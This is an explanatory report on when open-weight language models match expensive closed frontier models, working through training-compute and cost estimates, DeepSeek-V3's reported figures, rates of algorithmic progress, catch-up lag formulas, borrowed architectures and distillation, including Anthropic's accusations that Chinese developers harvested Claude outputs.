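# When Open AI Models Match Costly Frontier Models, and Whether a Nine-Figure Model Can Be Released Openly

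## Open weights, training compute and what a run costs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Some developers publish the weights as files that anyone can download and run. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have done so with many of their leading models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access as a service. These closed models are at the frontier, the best performance that any publicly available model has reached at a given date. Open-weight models trail the frontier by three to seven months, according to measurements in *Open-weight models*, a running collection by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI.

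People often confuse two questions about this gap. The matching question is how soon an open-weight model performs as well as an expensive closed one. The release question is whether a developer will publish the weights of a model that cost $100 million or more to train. An open-weight model matches a closed one if it scores at least as high on the same measure, even if it doesn't replicate the older model and cost less to train.

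GPT-4 shows why matching a nine-figure model and releasing one openly are separate questions. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it cost "more than" $100 million to train, according to Fortune (2024). Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It gives the model 126 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scores 148 on the same index, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over a quarter of GPT-4's. An open model has therefore matched GPT-4, but this doesn't show whether a nine-figure model can be released openly, because Kimi K2.5 probably cost far less to train. A company could also spend $100 million on a model, publish the weights, and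 still trail a closed model from the year before.

### What "open" covers

People often use "open source" loosely for any model with downloadable weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release data it cannot share, but it must describe where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them.

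Hardly any well-known model meets that standard. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that included the data recipe. Fully open models do exist, though, and Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a national model that a Swiss public consortium released with its weights, data and training code. That model was evidently not one of the sixteen.

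Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, but this alone does not make them open-source AI, according to the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Licences also differ among open-weight models, sometimes within one family. Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted in use and Kimi K2.5 as unrestricted.

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the data and code are public. A strictly open-source model also comes with its data and code, and its licence does not limit the field of use. The choice of term alone can decide whether a release counts as open. None of Mozilla's sixteen models would count under the strict definition, however much they had cost, and two forecasters who both wrote "open source" could score the same release in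 opposite ways if only one of them meant the strict definition.

### Tokens, experts and active parameters

The cost of training depends mostly on how much arithmetic it takes, which depends on the amount of text and the size of the model. Developers measure text in tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in December 2024, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Size is harder to define, because many large models use only a small part of their network at a time.

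In a dense model, every parameter (used here interchangeably with "weight") helps process every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, is a dense model. A mixture-of-experts model instead splits most of its layers into many small blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V3, 58 of the 61 layers have this design. Each of those layers has 256 experts to choose from, plus a shared expert that processes every token. The layer scores how well each of the 256 suits the token and picks the eight with the highest scores. It then runs the token through those eight and the shared expert, and adds up the results, weighting the chosen eight by their scores.

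DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, its active parameters, for any one token. Training compute scales with the active count. Different tokens go to different experts, so the model can store more than a dense model with 37 billion parameters could, but anyone who runs it has to keep all 671 billion available. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, activates a smaller share, using 16 of 896 experts and 104 billion of 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

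### From operations to dollars

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic additions and multiplications, that go into training a model. A rule of thumb gives it from two numbers:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations training performs per active parameter for each token. The forward pass through the network uses two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much arithmetic, adding four more. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide adds a multiplier for developers who go over the same data more than once. The rule leaves out most of the arithmetic of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* drops that term because it is small when the training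 texts are short.

To get from operations to money takes three further inputs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set out the formula that they used for Epoch AI:

Cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

GPUs are the chips that do the training. The bracket gives the useful operations that one chip performs in an hour, so dividing by it converts operations into GPU-hours. Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It always falls well short of 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for data from one another. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 per cent for the main stage of training. Their reference chip was Nvidia's H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower connections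 between chips. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

Together, those two ranges change the cost estimate by a factor of nearly five. With Denain and Wu's inputs, Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations would cost between about $7 million and $33 million. The operation count is also uncertain. Epoch AI labels it "likely", by which it means within a factor of ten either way, so a nine-figure run is improbable but possible.

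Estimates for closed models are usually more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but it labels the figure "speculative", meaning within a factor of 31. Grok 4 scores 147 on the ECI, one point below Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released half a year later. By the central estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about an eighty-sixth of the compute, but the two error ranges overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller.

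### DeepSeek-V3 worked through

DeepSeek published nearly every input for its own model, so the sum involves little guesswork. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training, the long main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Hence:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An estimate of DeepSeek-V3's training compute that counted all 671 billion parameters would be 18 times too high, because the model uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 GPUs and needed 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one to let the model handle longer inputs and one, called post-training, to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant.

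| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is DeepSeek's assumption about what an H800 would cost to rent.

We can check whether the GPU-hours fit the operation count by calculating the utilisation they imply. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by 2.664 million GPU-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. The H800's peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, so utilisation is 35 per cent. With that value, the formula gives the expected pre-training cost of $5.3 million.

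DeepSeek's engineers measured a slightly higher 39 per cent, or 44 per cent if attention is counted more generously (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). Attention seems to explain the difference from the 35 per cent calculated above. The engineers count 250 billion operations per token, while the rule of six gives 222 billion. Using their count in that calculation also gives 39 per cent. Their cluster processed about 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the figure in the table.

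Many people doubted the total. In a January 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil checked the calculation and found no sign that DeepSeek had understated its costs. Erdil put utilisation at 23 per cent, measured against the chip's peak of about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP8, the 8-bit format DeepSeek used for much of the arithmetic. The 35 per cent figure describes the same run measured against the 16-bit peak. Combining 23 per cent with the 16-bit peak would inflate the cost estimate by half.

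Erdil found it odd that the run had cost so much. The likely reason is the mixture of experts. The experts sit on different chips, and each token has to be sent to eight of them in layer after layer. Erdil roughly estimates that one leg of that traffic would have taken 11 days over the cluster's slower network, and that all the legs together could have taken longer than the run. DeepSeek avoided this by transferring data while the chips were computing and by steering tokens towards experts that were close together. A mixture of experts therefore saves a great deal of arithmetic, but lower chip utilisation offsets some of the saving.

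DeepSeek supplied the tokens, hours and throughput used in these checks, so they show only that the company's figures are consistent with one another and with what the hardware can do. This is weaker evidence than an audit would provide, but considerably stronger than an unsupported claim.

DeepSeek-V3 still took far fewer GPU-hours to train than a dense model. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on about the same amount of text, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out. That is 11 times DeepSeek-V3's total, and Llama also has 11 times as many active parameters. In DeepSeek's own tests, its base model still did better than Llama on most benchmarks, scoring 64.4 against 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam across academic subjects.

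### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek states that its total covers only the official training of the model and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments. An ablation is a trial run that adds or removes one component to measure its effect. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a few, and the large ones it includes are four runs that trained models with 20.9 billion active parameters on 540 or 578 billion tokens each. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, these published runs alone used about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP in total, between 8 and 9 per cent of the compute used for pre-training.

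During post-training, DeepSeek passed on reasoning ability from one of its R1 models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The table's $10,000 for post-training can hardly include the cost of making that R1 model either. DeepSeek later disclosed that training R1 had cost $294,000 on top of the base model, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*. Erdil, who had to guess at some of the settings, had estimated about $1 million, roughly three times as much. An error of that size is fairly typical of outside estimates when a developer withholds one or two inputs.

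Final-run cost is the price of the computing used to train the released model. Programme cost also includes experiments, failed runs, synthetic data, staff and other development spending.

The $5.576 million covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek has not published a cost for the whole V3 programme, but at the three other developers that Denain and Wu examined, final runs took only a minority of the spending on research computing. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That figure is a poor measure of V3's cost, because DeepSeek shares the servers with the investment firm High-Flyer, and they are also used for trading and for running finished models. Still, a newcomer with $5.6 million and no prior research could not have made V3.

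The cost of the final training run can fall while the cost of development as a whole rises. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but probably took more over its whole development. A model can therefore cost more than $100 million by one measure and far less by the other. Fortune called Altman's figure for GPT-4 vague, and it is unclear which cost he meant.

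## How frontier costs rise while the cost of matching an older model falls

Altman put the cost of GPT-4 at "more than" $100 million, while *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated $40 million. Both figures could be right, because they probably include different costs. The $40 million covers only the final training run, and includes only electricity and the value the hardware lost during that run. To estimate that loss, Cottier and colleagues started from the purchase price of the chips, servers and network, assumed that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value a year as better chips appear, and charged the run for its chip-hours at that rate. Buying GPT-4's hardware outright would have cost about $800 million.

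The same method puts the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development, including experiments, at $90 million. In the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied closely, hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the development cost, and staff made up most of the rest. Those shares would put GPT-4's total development cost at roughly $140 million to $190 million, which fits Altman's remark better than the cost of the final run does.

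### The largest runs

Cottier and colleagues applied their method to 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The cost of the final training run rose 2.4-fold a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs estimated from cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year, so the growth rate is much more reliable than the dollar figure for any one model. If the trend continues from GPT-4, a final training run would cost $1 billion around the start of 2027.

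More recent data show faster growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. It also reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023. The three figures roughly agree, since dividing 5 by 1.49 implies that costs grow 3.4-fold a year. The older sample went back to the 2010s and included systems other than language models, which may be why its rate is lower.

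Some of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, they will have to add chips faster, or compute will grow more slowly.

Whether any single training run has cost more than $1 billion depends on how the cost is calculated. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known run. Denain and Wu's formula puts its cost at about $1.1 billion, assuming 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. Their full ranges for those two inputs give anything from $600 million to $2.8 billion, and the operation count is speculative. The record is lower under the amortised method that put GPT-4 at $40 million. In *The price of the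 frontier*, Poleg tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database and shows that the cost rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, which implies a record of about $400 million, or perhaps $800 million at rental prices.

A model from July 2025 still holds the record for compute, most likely because developers have disclosed too little about their later models for anyone to make a good estimate. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains an outsider's guess that Anthropic's Mythos 5 has about 1.3 trillion active parameters, compared with about 50 billion for most open-weight models. At the prices used above for Grok 4, a model of that size would cost $1 billion to train on 57 trillion tokens, about four times as much text as DeepSeek-V3 had.

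Company accounts also suggest that frontier costs are rising. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026 alone. If OpenAI's spending on final runs grew as fast as its total compute spending, it would reach about $4.5 billion in 2026, spread over several models. Jeetu Patel, the president of the network-equipment maker Cisco, has said that training one frontier model costs $3 billion to $5 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. His figure is weak evidence, because Cisco sells to data centres and his remark doesn't specify which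 costs are included. Still, at least one final run had probably cost more than $1 billion at rental prices by late 2026, though the evidence is indirect.

### Cheaper chips

The cost of matching an older model falls as chips do more arithmetic per dollar and as better methods and data reduce the arithmetic needed.

The gain from chips is the smaller of the two and the easier to measure. The compute that a dollar buys grows by 49 per cent a year, which means it doubles every 1.7 years, and a tenfold saving from hardware alone would take nearly six years. The gain is uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending, so a developer who cannot get the newest generation misses most of the improvement.

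### Better algorithms and data

Researchers usually call the second trend algorithmic progress and measure it as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The standard older estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that developers had tested on the same bodies of text, and fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

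Error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective tokens)^β

A, B, α and β are constants. "Effective" means the actual number multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication. If a 2023 model predicts text better than a 2018 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the difference counts as an improvement in algorithms. The compute needed for a given error halved an estimated every 8.4 months or so, a fall of a little under threefold a year. This estimate covers pre-training but not post-training.

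Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the ECI to place models on a single scale of capability, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The capability gained by scaling up compute with an unchanged recipe is k, and the quality of the recipe is b. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained in four sizes, k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that only wanted to maintain capability could therefore divide its compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, every year.

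Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated the fall in compute more directly. Scher used the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each of several scores on the index, Scher selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The slope is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

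In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues instead trained small models with and without particular innovations, measured how much compute each innovation saved, and extrapolated to larger runs. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, isolated progress at fixed data and model size. Anson Ho, who led both Ho studies, weighed most of this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and gave a best guess for all training, including post-training.

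| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Experiments, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1× | none |
| Gundlach, follow-up | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | none |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models, distilled ones left out | 6× | 1–50× |
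| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement covering all training | 10× | 2–50× |

Reviews published in 2026 also give different estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60 times.

### Why the estimates disagree

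Much of the disagreement is about what to include. Scher separates catch-up progress, meaning how fast the compute needed for an already demonstrated capability falls, from frontier progress, meaning how much algorithmic improvements would strengthen the best model at a given level of compute. Catch-up can be faster because a follower can learn from the leader's model or train on its outputs. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate because the compute of the final run understates what it took to make them, while Scher kept them in. Scher's choice is better for estimating the cost of matching an older model, since a follower pays only for its own run.

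Data quality matters too. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year would make the later model a million times more efficient. Changes in network design can hardly account for that. Ho suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data, including text generated by other models, but is not sure that the numbers add up. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues did not test data or cover reasoning models, so their 2.1-fold rate is probably too low for a follower in 2026.

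A harder problem in the same experiments is that the gains depend on the size of the training run. Of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, 88 per cent (in logarithms) came from two changes that are worth more in larger runs. These were the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformer, which today's language models use, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. They put the total gain since 2012 at 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023 runs, but it may have been only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations. The measured gain also depends on the model used as a baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with a dense transformer.

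*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case of this, in which a better algorithm helps only developers with enough compute to use it. If something like that holds, a follower with a small budget gains less from each advance than the leader does. This probably matters little to the companies that come close to the frontier, though, because a tenth of Grok 4's compute is still 5 × 10²⁵ operations, billions of times more than the small runs in which the gains nearly vanished. The scale effect is also uncertain at this size because, as Epoch AI notes, the experiments had to be extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude.

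Much of the remaining spread is statistical. In the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, the result depends entirely on k. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a fourfold fall per year, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and a twentyfold fall. Scher's approach avoids k but has few models at each score, and its slopes range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on the post blamed Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers seem to have made up for inefficient methods with more compute. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew that objection.

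The critic's other points are harder to dismiss. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, or the questions may leak into the training data. Reasoning models also score higher partly because they use more compute for each answer, which training compute does not include. In Scher's own spot check, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with a tenth of the training compute. That is a decline of roughly 40-fold a year, but the newer model wrote such long answers that it cost more to run. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold over the next year, not far from Scher's 20-fold.

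The price of using AI at a given level of performance has also dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Roodman (2026) in *The plunging price of thought*. This price is different from the cost of training, and it reflects cheaper chips and changes in pricing as well as better models. For open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an algorithmic gain of only 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for hardware. Price trends therefore give some reason to doubt the highest training estimates.

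For a company trying to match a benchmark score, an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold a year looks too low, because it leaves out post-training and most of what a follower can borrow. Tenfold is a reasonable central guess, with a very wide margin of error. Chips also get cheaper by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so the dollar cost of matching the score would fall about 4.5-fold a year under the first estimate or 15-fold under the second.

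### How long a follower has to wait

Suppose that a model cost C to train, that a follower can spend B, and that the cost of matching falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, matching costs C ÷ r^t. The follower can afford it once that equals B, which gives

t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r)

Suppose a model cost $100 million and a follower has $10 million. If r is 3, the follower waits ln(10) ÷ ln(3), or about 2.1 years. If r is 10, the wait is exactly one year. The wait grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets, so a follower with only $1 million would wait twice as long.

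Followers' budgets can grow as well. If B grows by a factor of g each year, the two trends close the gap together:

t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r × g)

The table gives the wait in months for a follower who starts with a tenth of the leader's budget.

| Yearly fall in the cost of matching (r) | Fixed budget | Budget doubles yearly | Budget grows 3.5× yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 | 15 | 12 |
| 4.5× (3× from algorithms, 1.5× from chips) | 18 | 13 | 10 |
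| 10× | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 15× (10× from algorithms, 1.5× from chips) | 10 | 8 | 7 |

The last column matches the growth of costs at the frontier. A follower whose budget grows at that rate continues to spend a tenth of what the leader spends and trails each new model by the same number of months. If its budget grows more slowly, the delay gets longer with each new model.

Epoch AI measured lags of three to seven months, much shorter than the 25 months in the table's first cell and shorter than nearly all the other values. Catching up in four months with a tenth of the budget would require r × g to be 1,000.

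Larger budgets could explain some of the difference. At r = 15, a follower with 40 per cent of the leader's budget would need only four months. But the few known budgets are much smaller than that. Denain and Wu's figures imply that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each spent around $30 million on final runs over roughly a year, mostly in 2025 for MiniMax and from mid-2024 for Z.ai. OpenAI's $500 million in 2024 was more than 15 times what either spent.

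Faster progress does not close the gap by itself either. Even with Scher's 60-fold rate and cheaper chips, a follower with a tenth of the budget still waits six months to match the leader. The follower can cut its costs further through imitation, by skipping the experiments and training on the leader's outputs. Benchmarks may also overstate how close the follower is, if its model matches the leader's on the tests but does worse on other work.

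The formula itself has two weaknesses. It treats C as the lowest price at which anyone could have built the model at the time, but some leaders overspend. Grok 4 probably used more compute than it needed. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Treating that whole difference as progress would imply a rate of 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year. The formula also counts the follower's development time from the leader's release. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training alone took about 54 days, and DeepSeek had to run experiments first. A developer who trails by only three or four months must have started well before the leader's release, so a short lag partly reflects parallel development.

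### Why $100 million buys less of the frontier each year

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and its final training run had an amortised cost of about $40 million. If costs grew 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold a year, the most expensive runs would have passed $100 million about nine to thirteen months after its release. By July 2026, the most expensive run in the public data had an amortised cost of around $400 million.

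At $2 per GPU-hour and 25 per cent utilisation, $100 million pays for about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the number used to train GPT-4. The compute that $100 million buys grows by 49 per cent a year, while the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold. A developer that can afford a frontier run today but keeps its budget fixed could buy 30 per cent of a frontier run's compute after one year and 9 per cent after two.

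A developer with a fixed budget would still improve its models, because it would benefit from better algorithms too. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimates put k at 0.168, with b rising by 0.297 a year. By a rough calculation from these estimates, a fixed budget gains about 0.36 units of capability a year on their scale, and a frontier budget gains about 0.57, close to the 0.55 they measured at the frontier. The developer would move at just under two-thirds of the frontier's pace and fall about four months further behind each year.

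Frontier models outgrow a threshold set in operations faster than one set in dollars, because their training compute grows fivefold a year and their training cost 3.4-fold. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $225 million at the rates above. If chips keep improving by 49 per cent a year, the same run will cost less than $100 million after about two years, even with no change in the algorithm, and will no longer count as a nine-figure model.

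## How followers save money: published methods, distillation and data

Even if the cost of matching a model fell 15-fold a year, a developer with a fixed budget a tenth of the leader's would need about ten months to catch up. Measured lags are as short as three months, partly because the pioneer has already paid to find out which methods work, and followers get much of that knowledge cheaply.

A method that everyone can use makes an older model cheaper to match, but it does not necessarily shorten the lag, because it also helps the leader build its next model. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that a follower narrows the gap only through savings that help it more than they help the leader. Ho concludes that such savings probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

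### Published methods

Chinese developers often publish long technical reports with their models, and other developers build on them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, builds on methods from DeepSeek. As a language model processes text, it stores a set of numbers for each token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This takes a lot of memory when the text is long. DeepSeek-V2, released in 2024, introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the stored numbers.

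Moonshot adopted MLA and added a gate to it, but uses it in only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*. The other 69 use Moonshot's own Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), whose memory stays a fixed size instead of growing with the text. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text quadruples the work, while KDA's work only doubles. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Moonshot put an MLA layer after every three KDA layers because KDA is less expressive.

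Moonshot also changed DeepSeek's method of balancing the experts. A mixture of experts wastes chips when some experts receive too many tokens and others sit idle. In training V3, DeepSeek added a correction to each expert's score, then repeatedly raised it by a fixed step for underused experts and lowered it for overused ones. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that engineers have to tune that step by hand, because a small step adapts slowly and a large one makes the load swing back and forth. Moonshot calculates the correction directly. With 16 of 896 experts active for each token, each expert should handle about 1.8 per cent of tokens, so the training software sets its correction at the level where that share of tokens qualifies.

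Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that these and other changes improved "overall scaling efficiency" about 2.5-fold over Kimi K2, released a year earlier. The new recipe should therefore need about 40 per cent of the compute for the same result. Moonshot measured this gain itself, and the gain comes from better training data as well as new architecture. Kimi K2 already used MLA, DeepSeek's attention method, so the 2.5-fold figure excludes most of what Moonshot saved by borrowing it.

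The South Korean operator SK Telecom borrowed even more of its design. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its model *A.X K2*, which has 61 layers and 256 experts, as DeepSeek-V3 does. Also like DeepSeek-V3, it uses eight of those experts per token plus a shared one. It uses MLA and a later DeepSeek method for handling long texts as well. SK Telecom planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 860,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as many, though on slower chips.

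Moonshot's work is spreading in the same way. According to Kimi (2026), Moonshot contributed code for KDA to vLLM, a widely used program for running models. By September, academics had extended the method in *Complex KDA* (2026).

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can read these reports too, and they publish much less in return. Published methods therefore do more to lower the cost of matching older models than to close the gap with the newest ones. Followers can sometimes reconstruct an unpublished method once they know that it works. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a system that scored 80 per cent on one accuracy measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90, with perhaps half the compute. Several developers similarly produced reasoning models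 within months of OpenAI's first, o1. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving.

### What distillation transfers

Closed developers sell access to their models' output, and a follower can train on it. In the original form of distillation, a student model learns from the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only finished text, so a follower has to train on the answers and any reasoning it can obtain. The follower can also use the closed model to grade its own model's attempts during training.

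DeepSeek tested this openly by training several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, from its reasoning model R1. The table gives their scores, as reported by Epoch AI, on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a science test (GPQA Diamond).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
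| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student keeps 95 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score more than a hundredfold on MATH and several-fold on GPQA Diamond.

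The evidence is more limited for broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although the smaller model does much worse on some benchmarks. Ho guesses from such cases that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

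A threefold saving would still matter a good deal. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could do what would otherwise take three tenths, and if the cost of matching a given model falls 15-fold a year, the follower's wait to match the leader's model would drop from ten months to just over five. However, some estimates of how fast that cost falls already include distilled models, so this calculation may count part of the saving twice.

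Distillation also leaves a follower with a lot to pay for. The student needs a capable base model, and small students tend to remember fewer facts. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, has pointed out that good reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error. A follower has to build and run that training itself. It also can't distill a model that the leader keeps for internal use.

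### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said MiniMax targeted Claude's ability to use tools and to program with little supervision. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic attributed each campaign with "high confidence", mainly from its own records of the requests.

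Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens or more, if an exchange averages 10,000 tokens. That is at least 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1, but less than 1 per cent of the text in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. At $15 per million tokens, the price Kimi lists for Kimi K3's output, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million, about a twentieth of what MiniMax spent on final runs in roughly a year. Lambert thinks this much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training.

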